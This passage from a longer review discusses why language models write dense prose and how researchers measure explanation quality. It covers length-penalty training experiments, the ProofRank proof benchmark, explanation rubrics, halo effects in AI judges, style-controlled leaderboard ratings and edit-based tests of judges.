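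This evidence still comes from only one model family, and the three-step comparison covers only the essays, because base models cannot hold a chat. Olmo Think also ran with a different system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation), because its software discarded the one that the other models received. Developers usually change the training examples as well as the reward when they build a reasoning model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

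Newer models do not always use difficult constructions more often. Claude Opus 5.5 used them less often than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons across the features and settings, and in eight of those comparisons the 95% intervals did not overlap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the newer model as a major step up in performance, so a model can improve at its tasks while using fewer difficult constructions.

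Graphite, a marketing agency, compared articles by ten models with human articles on 9,974 matched topics. Its measure of how far a model's word use differs from people's fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5 (Franzen, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often…*). But Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) finds that the word choice of OpenAI's GPT models has been moving away from human writing.

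Arena, which runs the Chatbot Arena votes, analysed replies from August and September 2026. According to IT之家's *AI写作特征减少* (2026), a Chinese news report, average sentence length fell from 12.14 words in Opus 5 to 10.03 in Opus 5.5, while average reply length grew from 453 words to 481. Spreading the content over more, shorter sentences could make replies less dense, but readers also have more to read.

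### Training a small model to be brief

Clark and colleagues could not retrain a frontier model, so they tested their proposed cause on a small one, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model had to turn a structured description of an event into one sentence. For the event "mail", the agent "he", the recipient "the kids" and the theme "a book", both "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" are correct.

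The training tasks covered four choices of this kind. In three of them, one option was shorter by one token, the unit of text that a model processes, usually a word or part of one:

- "gave his wife a gift" or "gave a gift to his wife"
- "the book the professor wrote" or "the book that the professor wrote"
- "knew the answer was wrong" or "knew that the answer was wrong"

The fourth choice, "picked up the book" or "picked the book up", served as a control because both versions have the same length.

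A program scored each sentence:

reward = (correct × properly formatted) − λ × (number of tokens)

Correctness and format each score 1 or 0, and either phrasing of an event counts as correct. λ is the penalty per token, which was 0, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1 depending on the run.

For each description, the model wrote 16 sentences, and training made those with rewards above the average for the 16 more likely. Suppose all 16 are correct, half of them include an optional "that", and λ is 0.1. The sentences without "that" then score 0.05 above the average and the others 0.05 below it. Since every sentence is correct, only the difference in length affects the training at this point.

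Half the runs also included a KL penalty, the term described earlier that keeps a model close to its original version. It was weighted by β = 0.04. For two equally correct phrasings, the balance between the penalties has an exact solution:

log(new odds of the short form) = log(original odds) + λΔ / β

Δ is the number of tokens saved. With λ = 0.1 and Δ = 1, the last term is 2.5, which multiplies the odds by about 12. A model that started out using the two forms equally often would end up using the short one about 92% of the time, but only 56% of the time with λ = 0.01. If β is zero, there is no such balance, and the shift continues for as long as training does.

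The runs broadly matched this. With the KL penalty, use of the short forms rose gradually as λ increased. Without it, any length penalty made the model choose the short form almost every time, in more than 98% of cases for the two choices involving "that". People vary more, and are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, so a model that always drops it also drops it where it would help most.

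The runs with λ = 0 are the closest to outcome-only training, because their reward depends only on correctness and format. Without the KL penalty, use of the short form in these runs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed, which sets the chance events in training. This reward therefore did not consistently push the model towards compressed phrasing. The phrasing depended on chance, and adding even a small length penalty was enough to determine it.

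Clark and colleagues also tested whether the habit spread to constructions outside the training tasks. It spread to two similar ones, "was sure (that) the door was locked" and "spoke slowly so (that) we could follow along". Only one of four less similar constructions shifted, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only without the KL penalty. Passives and "(in order) to" did not shift. The model already used "all the cookies" instead of "all of the cookies" almost every time, so that test could show little change.

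The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar even when no one asks for dense language. But shorter sentences aren't always harder to read. "A falling branch hit it" is shorter than "it was hit by a falling branch" and at least as easy to read. The experiment did not test stacked nouns or inanimate subjects, and it does not establish that developers penalised length when they trained the frontier models.

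Frontier models are usually trained on human ratings as well. Clark and colleagues cite earlier work which found that training on human feedback rewards longer outputs, and they conclude that a pressure towards density more plausibly comes from verifiable rewards. Training on both could produce long replies made of dense sentences, so the length of a reply does not show whether its sentences are dense.

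### What the laboratories say about their models' prose

Anthropic's guidance to developers describes problems with both the length and density of its models' replies. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* lists verbosity as a behaviour that may need adjusting. Anthropic says the model's default replies are longer than those of earlier Opus models, and that lowering the effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks, does not reliably shorten them.

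*Claude Fable 5.1 提示指南*, Anthropic's prompting guide for a later model, reports that the model uses few stock phrases and little unexplained jargon, but that its prose is sometimes denser than Fable 5's, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks. The dependency measure in the study above would largely miss this change because it adjusts for sentence length and leaves out the longest sentences. Testers at Every, which makes a document editor, found Fable 5.1's explanations easier to follow than its predecessor's, though the model still routinely exceeded the word counts they asked for.

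The guide recommends telling Fable 5.1 to avoid "mannered prose", which uses metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. Its examples do not fit the density explanation well, because they save no words. "A dial worth turning" has as many words as "a parameter worth varying", and "this point earns its keep" is longer than "this point still matters". "Earns its keep" also gives an inanimate subject a verb that normally needs a living one, one of the features the models overuse most consistently. Phrases like these may come from some other part of training, such as ratings by people or AI judges who liked lively writing. Clark and colleagues note that earlier researchers have linked human feedback to the overuse of particular words.

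OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* calls that model's default style efficient and direct. OpenAI also warns that conversational products may need explicit guidance on warmth, rationale and formatting. A customer may therefore get an answer without reasons unless the developer asks for them.

Both companies treat style as something instructions can change. Anthropic says that even the single sentence "Please remove all mannered prose" usually works on Fable 5.1. If so, training has changed the model's default style without removing its ability to write plainly, and any score for its writing will depend partly on the testers' instructions.

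## Can the quality of an explanation be measured apart from its correctness?

Anyone who scores a model's explanations has to decide how to score one that is false. One view is that a wrong explanation cannot be a good one. Another is that correct explanations still differ in ways worth measuring. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues accept both views in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), which introduces ProofRank, a benchmark that compares mathematical proofs written by different models.

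### The case for requiring truth

*Explanation, Truth and Structural Realism* adopts the standard view in the philosophy of science that a successful explanation has to be true in some respects. It can be approximate, however. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, explains the orbits of the planets well enough for most purposes, even though Einstein's theory is more accurate.

The clear but wrong answer about the shop's price fails even this looser requirement, because it explains why the price returns to its starting level, which doesn't happen.

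Scoring the writing regardless of truth also raises a practical worry. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) cites research in which models' answers to programming questions often contained incorrect information, yet users could still prefer them because they were well written.

A model can give the right final answer and still explain it wrongly. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) reviews studies in which models answered a reading question correctly but explained its subquestions inaccurately, or struggled to say why the other options were wrong. A benchmark that requires true explanations therefore has to check the reasoning as well as the answer, and checking reasoning is much harder to automate.

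### The case for measuring quality separately

Two correct proofs can differ a great deal. One ProofRank problem is to find the largest number of rooks that fit on a 2025 by 2025 grid if no rook may attack four others. A rook attacks the nearest rook in each direction along its row and column. The answer is 8,096, and two of the models proved it in different ways.

Step-3.5-Flash started with the number of border cells, 4 × 2025 − 4 = 8,096. A rook inside the border must be the outermost rook in at least one direction, or it would attack four others, so the border cell in that direction is empty. Each inside rook therefore has at least one empty border cell that no other inside rook shares, and the total cannot exceed 8,096. Gemini 3 Flash instead defined several overlapping sets of rooks, added their sizes, subtracted the overlap and then adjusted for the first and last occupied rows.

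Two annotators compared the proofs independently and agreed on every point. They judged the first proof wordier (653 words against 526) but more elegant and insightful, and the second harder in both its ideas and its calculations.

*Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2023) provides similar evidence from readers' ratings. It describes CheckMate, a platform where people work with a model and rate each reply on several scales. Ratings for correctness and helpfulness usually rose and fell together, but sometimes diverged.

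Some would say that wrong explanations also differ in quality, since a clear one makes its error easier to find. This is consistent with the truth requirement if "quality" here means usefulness to someone checking the work rather than success as an explanation. But quality and correctness can still affect each other. A proof that spells out every step contains more statements that could be false than a vague sketch does, so a model that explains itself fully has more chances to make an error.

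### Correctness as a precondition

Petrov and colleagues compare two models' proofs of a problem only if both pass a correctness filter, and then score how the proofs differ.

ProofRank has 382 problems, each with a single final answer. Of these, 241 come from IMO-AnswerBench, a collection of high-school competition problems, and the rest from contests on MathArena. Petrov and colleagues left out the easiest contest problems, where the models' solutions would probably look alike, and any problem without a public human solution. They had considered problems that ask for a proof rather than a final answer, but the best AI judges cost too much to use at that scale, and cheaper ones were inaccurate or favoured certain models.

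The filter has two stages, both run with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The first compares the final answer with the known one. The second checks whether the proof justifies the answer. It allows small slips but rejects a proof that omits substantial algebra or calls a difficult step trivial.

Petrov and colleagues tested the filter by comparing its verdicts with those of GPT-5.4, a stronger model. The answer check alone agreed with GPT-5.4 on 73% of solutions, the completeness check alone on 88%, and the two together on 91.5%. Petrov and colleagues then read the 17 solutions on which the full filter and GPT-5.4 disagreed, and found that the filter was right about four and wrong about 13. The percentages imply a sample of 200, so 13 errors give an accuracy of 93.5%. A smaller model trained specifically to check proofs reached 71.5%.

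That 93.5% assumes that the filter and GPT-5.4 were right whenever they agreed, so any shared errors would lower it. In ten of the 13 known errors, the filter accepted a proof that lacked an important step. A proof that passes the filter has the right answer and looks complete, but it may still contain a false step, because the judge in the second stage is instructed to look for sufficient detail and not to verify the proof's overall correctness.

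### The five metrics

Petrov and colleagues use five metrics to score the proofs that pass. Some readers would have good reason to want a low score on four of them.

| Metric | What it measures | Who might prefer a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | How little of the text a rewrite can remove while keeping the argument | A novice, or anyone who has to check every step |
| Computational ease | Which of two proofs takes less time to follow line by line, given its notation and calculations | A reader who wants a mechanical but complete argument |
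| Cognitive simplicity | Which of two proofs needs fewer clever, specialised or interlocking ideas | A reader looking for a less standard approach |
| Diversity | How varied the methods are across four separate attempts at a problem | A user who wants the same question to get the same answer |
| Adaptivity | How often the model can solve a problem by a method that the user names | Nobody |

An AI judge makes the comparisons for computational ease and cognitive simplicity. Diversity is measured on 119 problems for which people had found at least three distinct methods, and adaptivity is measured on 445 requests for a particular method across 237 problems. A teacher preparing students for an exam on one technique would care most about adaptivity.

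Conciseness depends on a ratio called compressibility:

C(p) = words in the proof ÷ words in its shortest equivalent

In practice, the "shortest equivalent" is a rewrite by GPT-OSS-120B, which is told to keep every critical step. A 700-word proof that reduces to 200 words has a compressibility of 3.5. A 300-word proof that reduces to 250 has a compressibility of 1.2, so it wins the comparison. Two proofs tie if their ratios differ by less than 10% of the larger one, as 1.2 and 1.3 do.

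The ratio measures padding, not length. A 700-word proof that nobody could shorten would have a ratio of 1 and would score better than the 300-word proof. This is deliberate, because some correct arguments need more words. In one comparison of two solutions to a probability problem, both annotators called the 479-word solution more verbose than the 539-word one because it spent more of its text on routine counting.

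### From comparisons to ratings

Petrov and colleagues turn the comparisons into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula described earlier, adding a term for AI judges' tendency to favour whichever solution comes first (or second). They then put each model's coefficient, β, on a wider scale:

rating = 400β + 1200

Ratings for cognitive simplicity vary fairly little among the 13 main models, from 1096 to 1338. That 242-point gap is a difference in β of 242 ÷ 400 = 0.605. Without the extra term, the judge would prefer the top model's proof to the bottom model's in about 65% of comparisons (1 / (1 + e^−0.605)). On conciseness, where the gap is more than 1,800 points, the judge would prefer the top model's proof in 99% of comparisons.

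A 400-point lead on this scale means a 73% chance of winning, compared with 91% on the chess-style scale described earlier.

### Accuracy and the other scores

Accuracy in this table is the share of the 382 problems for which the model's solution passed the filter.

| Model | Accuracy | Conciseness | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity | Diversity | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
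| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1944 | 1609 | 1256 | 1135 | 1619 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1295 | 1566 | 1338 | 1236 | 1484 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.0% | 1973 | 1636 | 1306 | 1246 | 1431 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 165 | 1027 | 1169 | 1287 | 1264 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 850 | 829 | 1182 | 1132 | 1139 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 34.3% | 1345 | 1151 | 1145 | 1194 | 1168 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 1051 | 1414 | 1215 | 1175 | 1011 |

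Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and adaptivity is 0.89. Much of this correlation comes from how adaptivity is scored, because an attempt that uses the requested method counts only if it is also correct. For the other four metrics, the correlation with accuracy is between 0.2 and 0.4. Petrov and colleagues conclude that these four metrics measure something that correctness does not.

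The individual models support that conclusion better than the correlations do. With only 13 models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. But Gemini 3.1 Pro is clearly accurate and still pads its proofs, which average 3.5 times the length of their rewrites, compared with 1.43 times for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This is partly because Gemini restates the goal at the start and the result at the end. Qwen3.5 has the lowest accuracy of the 13 but does well on computational ease, which Petrov and colleagues attribute largely to its tendency to use more elegant ideas, such as geometry arguments that avoid brute-force calculation.

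One of the three most accurate models leads on every ProofRank metric except diversity. So a user who chose a model by accuracy alone would probably get one that also scores quite well on the other metrics, but its proofs might still be very long-winded.

A weaker model passes the filter mostly on easier problems, which could distort its ratings. Petrov and colleagues checked for this by keeping only the 131 problems that at least nine of the 13 models had solved. The new rankings correlated with the original ones at 0.95 or higher on every metric.

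### What it costs to ask for shorter proofs

If an explanation's quality is separable from its correctness, researchers should be able to change one without changing the other. Petrov and colleagues reran 11 models with extra instructions that each targeted one metric.

| Instruction | Median change in the targeted rating | Median change in accuracy (percentage points) | Largest fall in accuracy for any model |
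|---|---|---|---|
| Use easier ideas | +66 | −1.8 | 14.7 |
| Use harder ideas | −262 | −1.1 | 11.8 |
| Calculate less | +250 | −2.3 | 13.4 |
| Calculate more | −181 | +0.5 | 13.4 |
| Be brief (mild) | +634 | −5.5 | 15.6 |
| Be brief (strong) | +1114 | −10.9 | 31.7 |

Nearly every model moved in the requested direction, and for most instructions accuracy usually fell only slightly. It fell most when models were told to be brief. The strong version of that instruction lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 93.4% to about 62%, because models that tried to be very brief omitted nontrivial steps or asserted them without proof. The mild version achieved 57% of the strong version's gain in conciseness with about half the loss in accuracy.

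Some of these losses come from something other than the requested style. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 13.4 points both when told to calculate less and when told to calculate more, while Gemini 3 Flash improved slightly under all six instructions. Changing the prompt or rerunning a model seems to change its accuracy somewhat, whatever the new instruction is.

Another part of the accuracy lost to brevity depends on how the filter distinguishes a short proof from an incomplete one. If a model solves a problem but leaves out a step that an expert could fill in at once, the second stage may reject the proof, and the omission then counts as lost accuracy. But whether a reader needs that step is a question about communication, so ProofRank's "accuracy" already includes some communicative quality, unlike the pure answer matching described earlier. With a filter designed for experts, brevity would probably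 reduce measured accuracy less.

The wording of the prompts adds to this problem. The standard prompt includes a rule against skipping computation steps, but the strong brevity prompt omits it. The published instructions for the completeness judge still state that the model received this rule, and that the judge should assume a model that skips a step doesn't know how to derive it. If Petrov and colleagues used those instructions for the brevity runs, the judge penalised models for breaking a rule they hadn't been given. The strong prompt also omits the request to box the final answer, which may have lost models a few more marks. The mild prompt keeps both the rule and the request, so its 5.5-point drop is better evidence of how much brevity lowers scores.

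A direct test would be to ask the model afterwards for each missing step. If the model could supply the step, it had probably solved the problem but written the solution too briefly. Petrov and colleagues report no such test.

### Rankings without the filter

Petrov and colleagues also reran four of the metrics on every solution, right or wrong. They left out adaptivity, which requires correct solutions by definition. Ratings fell in 18 of 20 cases for the five most accurate models and rose in 26 of 32 for the other eight.

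Including wrong proofs in the comparison raised Step-3.5-Flash's rating on computational ease from 1151 to 1477, which put it first. Many of its wrong solutions were high-level arguments that avoided the hard part of the problem, so they were short and easy to follow. Qwen3.5, the least accurate of the 13 models, came first on cognitive simplicity. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 1944 to 1569 on conciseness, although few of its own solutions were wrong, because its proofs were now compared with other models' simple but wrong ones.

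Checking only the final answer removes part of this effect. When Petrov and colleagues kept every solution with the right answer, whether or not it justified that answer, 50 of the 52 changes in rating went in the same direction as before, though most were smaller. Gemini 3 Flash gained even more than it had without any filter. The solutions that raised its rating most were apparently those that reached the right answer without a full argument, and grading only the final answer would have counted them as successes.

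This is strong evidence for checking correctness before comparing styles. It shows that metrics such as simplicity cannot distinguish a proof that is easy to follow from one that is easy because it leaves out the hard part. It doesn't prove that wrong explanations have no quality. One could still compare wrong solutions with each other, but Petrov and colleagues did not publish such a comparison.

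### The solutions that the filter discards

The filter makes the ratings easier to interpret, but it also removes the failed solutions that users would see, which make up about 70% of Qwen3.5's output. The standard prompt asks models to state clearly when they are unsure of a step. A solution that discloses a gap will usually fail the completeness check, as will one that hides it, so ProofRank gives no credit for disclosing the gap.

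Explanations of correct answers may be a poor guide to explanations of wrong ones. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compares the two in a different task, deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. With ordinary prompts, Claude 4.6's explanations were considerably more faithful when its decision was correct, with gaps of 0.47 and 0.48 in faithfulness score. For ChatGPT-5 and LLaMA 3.1, the gap was 0.05 or less. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced Claude's gap to 0.09. A benchmark that scored only explanations of correct answers would have overestimated the overall faithfulness of Claude's explanations, but not of the other two models'. ProofRank doesn't measure faithfulness, so its metrics may not behave the same way.

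### Agreement between the judge and people

GPT-OSS-120B makes most of ProofRank's judgements, so the validity of the ratings depends on whether people would judge the proofs similarly. Three of the paper's authors and one outside annotator with experience of the International Mathematical Olympiad compared pairs of proofs. Petrov and colleagues scored agreement as 100% for the same preference, 50% if only one person called a tie and 0% for opposite preferences, so random guessing would score about 50%.

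| Metric | Agreement between annotators | Agreement between the automatic metric and annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Computational ease | 84.8% | 82.1% |
| Cognitive simplicity | 80.7% | 85.3% |
| Conciseness | 58.2% | 59.9% |

On the first two metrics, the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. But the outside annotator judged only 22 pairs for each metric, and the authors had discussed the project together.

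Conciseness is a harder case, because the annotators agreed barely more often than chance. In one comparison, the first proof gave the same quantity three different names, the second had filler such as "All solutions hold perfectly without error", and the annotators disagreed about which was more verbose. Petrov and colleagues respond that the ratio replaces these impressions with a definite procedure. The procedure is fairly stable, since 94.1% of the rewrites were fully valid and using a different model to write them changed the ratings by only 4.1% on average. Still, conciseness is the metric that separates the models most, and it has the least support from human judgement. A gap as large as Gemini 3.1 Pro's probably reflects something readers would notice, but smaller gaps may not. Counting words would be worse, since it agreed with the annotators only 42.3% of the time.

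Comparing proofs in pairs works better than marking each one separately. When Petrov and colleagues had an AI judge score proofs from 0 to 10, its agreement with people fell to about 66% on both computational ease and cognitive simplicity. Their human annotators' marks, from 0 to 5, were also too noisy to use. This fits a suggestion by Sa, Alcock, Inglis and Tanswell, quoted in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), that mathematicians may have different absolute standards of beauty and still agree about which of two things is more beautiful.

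The judge also makes mistakes on individual pairs. It rated one of two nearly identical geometry proofs as more computationally demanding, although both annotators had recorded a tie. Petrov and colleagues think it probably reacted to that proof's longer layout and numbered steps. They point out that errors of this size average out over hundreds of comparisons. That is true of random errors, but a consistent bias against numbered steps would lower the rating of every model that uses them, and more comparisons would not correct it.

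### Which readers the scores suit

Adaptivity is the only metric on which a higher score is better for everyone, and accuracy largely predicts it. For the four metrics that accuracy does not predict, whether a higher or lower score is better depends on the reader. Petrov and colleagues therefore recommend using ProofRank to match a model to a use, not to pick a single winner. On this evidence, differences between correct proofs can be measured separately from correctness, but judging which proof is better usually requires knowing who will read it.

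None of the five metrics measures clarity directly. The algebraic answer about the shop's price, with its (1 + δ)(1 − δ), would score well on conciseness because it has almost nothing to cut, but the assistant could not follow it. The dense phrasing that Clark and colleagues criticise could even score better on compressibility, since text that already omits every optional word is hard to shorten.

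Mathematicians also disagree about what makes a proof good. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty is not simplicity*, found that mathematicians' descriptions of proofs vary along four dimensions (aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision) and that beauty and simplicity are almost unrelated. Mathematicians would therefore not necessarily admire a proof that rates highly for cognitive simplicity. In a later study, *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked 112 mathematicians to assess the same proof and found widespread disagreement on all four dimensions. ProofRank's annotators agreed more often, but they were comparing pairs, there were only four of them, and three had worked on the benchmark together.

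Petrov and colleagues propose to repeat the comparisons separately with school students, undergraduates, teachers, competition coaches and research mathematicians. That would show whether each group has stable preferences, but not whether it learns more from the proofs it prefers. Kinnear and Inglis (2025), in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, asked undergraduates to judge how beautiful a proof was and measured their understanding with a self-report and two tests. Students who said they understood the proof tended to rate it somewhat higher, but their test scores had almost no relationship with their ratings.

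## Can human raters and AI judges keep style and substance apart?

ProofRank removes wrong proofs before it compares the rest. In most evaluations, a rater instead scores each response on several qualities, whether or not it is correct. Those scores are useful only if the rater can judge each quality without being influenced by the others, which is hard for both people and AI judges.

### Two ways to score an explanation

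Teachers often grade essays with a rubric, and Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, designed one for explanations. It has three levels, each of which includes the one before:

- A commentary states a choice and gives a reason for it.
- A justification adds evidence.
- An argument adds emotional appeals or qualifiers that show where the writer stands.

The scorer starts at the lowest level and answers a series of yes-or-no questions. A good commentary must be grammatical, cohesive, coherent, concise, suitably worded and appropriate to its context. A good justification also needs plausible evidence, and a good argument needs a clear stance. The scorer stops at the first level where something is missing or wrong.

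Galvan-Sosa and colleagues tried the rubric on CUBE, their collection of about 26,000 explanations. In these, seven people and six models explain their answers to multiple-choice questions about common sense, logical fallacies, reading comprehension and the level of learners' essays. Only 5,060 of the explanations have quality scores. Two human experts and GPT-4o scored 920 of them, and GPT-4o alone scored the other 4,140.

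The raters judged few explanations bad. Of the commentaries they did judge bad, about 97% of the open models' and 99% of the closed models' failed on concision. One question asks for the fallacy when someone presses Luke to eat sheep's brains by mentioning starving children. A good explanation said that the reason had nothing to do with Luke's tastes, while a bad one restated the details about the menu and the starving children before making much the same point. People's bad explanations more often failed on coherence or, among the language-assessment experts, on grammar.

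The order of the questions affects this result. Scorers judge plausibility only at the second level, so a wordy explanation with implausible evidence counts as a wordy commentary, and they never record the problem with the evidence. The rubric also doesn't cover whether the chosen answer is right. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues deliberately kept explanations of wrong answers, and these can count as good if they are well written.

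Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026), in *T-FIX*, ask a narrower question: does an explanation use the considerations that an expert would use? They chose seven tasks in three fields (cosmology, psychology and medicine), such as classifying exploding stars and predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. For each task, an AI research tool drafted a list of criteria and experts corrected it. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 raises the risk. An automatic procedure that runs on GPT-5-mini then scores each explanation:

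1. It splits the explanation into single claims.
2. It discards claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help to explain the prediction, and groups the rest under the criteria they relate to.
3. It gives each group 1 for a full match with its criterion, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none.
4. It gives each claim the best score of any group that contains it, and gives discarded claims 0.

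explanation's score = sum of the claims' scores ÷ number of claims

Suppose an explanation of a sepsis prediction makes four claims. Two fully match a criterion, one partly matches, and the last is about the patient's calm manner, which doctors give little weight. The score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 4, or about 0.63. Two more irrelevant claims would lower it to 2.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.42, so the formula penalises padding. It doesn't reward completeness, because an explanation with only one claim, fully matching a criterion, would score 1.

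Scores varied widely by task. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.2-Pro averaged 0.90 on a cosmology task and 0.43 on sepsis. In most cases, Havaldar and colleagues found little or no correlation between a model's score and the accuracy of its predictions, so an explanation can mention the right considerations even when the prediction is wrong. They conclude that the best current models don't appear to rely on expert reasoning. That is a claim about faithfulness, but the score measures only what an explanation mentions, which may differ from what the model used.

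In both projects a language model gives most of the scores, so the results depend on how well it can judge each quality separately.

### The halo effect

Since at least 1920, psychologists have documented the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality influences their scores for another. Someone who likes the tone of an explanation may also mark it as more accurate. The effect is hard to detect because good qualities often occur together. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that correctness and helpfulness scores have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, a set of AI replies that people rated on several qualities. The raters may have let one score influence the other, or the scores may be correlated because incorrect replies are rarely helpful.

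Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate the two possibilities. Twelve AI judges marked 2,377 student essays, 977 in Portuguese and 1,400 in English. Marking essays poses the same difficulty as marking AI models' explanations, because the judge reads a text once and gives it several marks. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each mark from the quality of the essay, the strictness of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion, then looked at the differences between the predicted and actual marks. If a judge who is too generous to an essay's grammar also tends to be too generous to its argument, those differences are correlated. Sunkavalli used this correlation to measure halo.

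Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that AI judges were worse than trained human raters, with an average halo of 0.26 against 0.15. But the judges had marked Portuguese essays and the human raters had marked English ones, on different criteria. He then had 11 of the judges mark two sets of the English essays on the human raters' criteria.

| English essays | AI judges, range | AI judges, median | Human rater with less halo | Human rater with more halo |
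|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The AI judges still showed halo, but none showed more than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. Sunkavalli added this comparison after seeing the first result, and he regards the question as unresolved. The measure also depends heavily on whose marks he includes. The human raters' halo was between 0 and 0.26 when he analysed their marks alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when he added the judges' marks. The figures are therefore evidence that AI judges show no more halo than trained people, but they don't show that either group has little of it.

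### Length and formatting in preference votes

Preference votes come without reasons, so researchers have to infer what decided them. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, using earlier votes on 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena and 80 questions from MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. AI judges scored the responses on 12 qualities, and three of the researchers scored a sample. Correctness, completeness and plausibility were generally the best predictors of people's votes.

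This doesn't prove that plausible errors won votes, since correct answers also tend to sound right. The evidence on concision is less consistent. Going by Gemini's scores, concise responses were less likely to win on Chatbot Arena but more likely to win on MT-Bench.

Chatbot Arena's operators tackled the problem by adjusting the ratings. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reported that style had a strong effect on the leaderboard. Chiang and colleagues calculate the site's ratings with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no results, which makes it possible to add other influences on a vote to the same equation. With a and b again standing for the two models' ratings, the adjusted version is

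P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …))

Each d is the difference between the two responses in one style feature, such as length or the amount of Markdown (the code for headings, lists and bold type), and each γ is the weight of that feature. The regression estimates the weights and the ratings together from the votes, and the weights are the same for every model. If all the weights are zero, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula.

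Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A always writes longer answers, and the extra length is worth 0.4 in the equation. A then wins about 60% of the votes. The ordinary formula would rate A 0.4 higher, or about 70 points on the chess-style scale described earlier. If length generally has this effect in votes between other models, the adjusted formula attributes the 0.4 to length and gives A and B the same rating.

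When LMSYS adjusted its ranking for length and Markdown, GPT-4o-mini fell and Anthropic's Claude models rose. Users had been puzzled that GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and that the Claude models ranked so low. Those models are now out of date, but the method has spread. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and Li, extended it to the number of emojis and to how positive or negative a response sounds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, Markdown and the time a response takes to load.

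AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, applies a similar correction to an AI judge. The judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the length-controlled version uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. This corrects only for length, whereas Chatbot Arena's method corrects people's votes for several features.

### Is a preference for length a bias?

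The regression shows that longer answers win more votes than the models' ratings would predict, but it can't show why. The shop assistant from the earlier example might prefer the answer that goes from 100 to 120 to 96 over a bare "4% lower" because she can follow it. Another voter might choose the padded one of two complete answers because it looks more thorough, even though the extra words don't help. Both votes increase the weight on length, so the adjustment removes credit from the helpful steps as well as the padding.

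The adjusted rating therefore estimates which model would win if both responses had the same length and formatting. This is useful, but it doesn't measure which model communicates better, because choosing the right length is part of communicating well.

Better models may also happen to write in a particular style. Chen, Chiang and Li acknowledge that their analysis is observational, and that a positive tone may go together with better answers for reasons they didn't measure. If so, the regression could attribute some of the effect of answer quality to style.

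CUBE's results make it less likely that voters who prefer longer answers always do so because the length helps them. Raters who judged concision as a separate criterion found wordiness to be the models' main fault. But those raters applied a written definition to explanations of multiple-choice answers, while Chatbot Arena visitors vote on answers to their own questions. To find out how much of the preference is bias, someone would have to lengthen the same answers in two ways, with useful steps and with padding, and compare the votes.

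### Testing a judge with small edits

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used edits of this kind to test AI judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. The researchers argue that a judge is valid only if its verdict stays the same when an edit preserves the claim's meaning and changes when an edit alters what the claim commits its author to.

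Both conditions are necessary. A judge could be stable by giving every claim the same verdict, but it would be useless. A judge could also catch every change in substance by changing its verdict after any edit, but it would then react to a new font or word order too. Most earlier tests of AI judges checked only for stability.

The meaningful edits either widened a claim's scope or made the claim stronger. For example, if the evidence supports the sentence "The drug may reduce pain in adults with arthritis," changing "adults with arthritis" to "adults" widens the scope, and removing "may" makes the claim stronger. Three people checked 478 edited sentences without knowing which sentence in each pair had been edited, and Chen and colleagues kept the edits that a majority judged to have the intended effect.

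| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it changed |
|---|---|---|
| New format | No | 2.9% |
| New tone | No | 5.3% |
| New word or clause order | No | 8.4% |
| Stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extension to another field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | Yes | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added, such as "substantially" | Yes | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed, such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |

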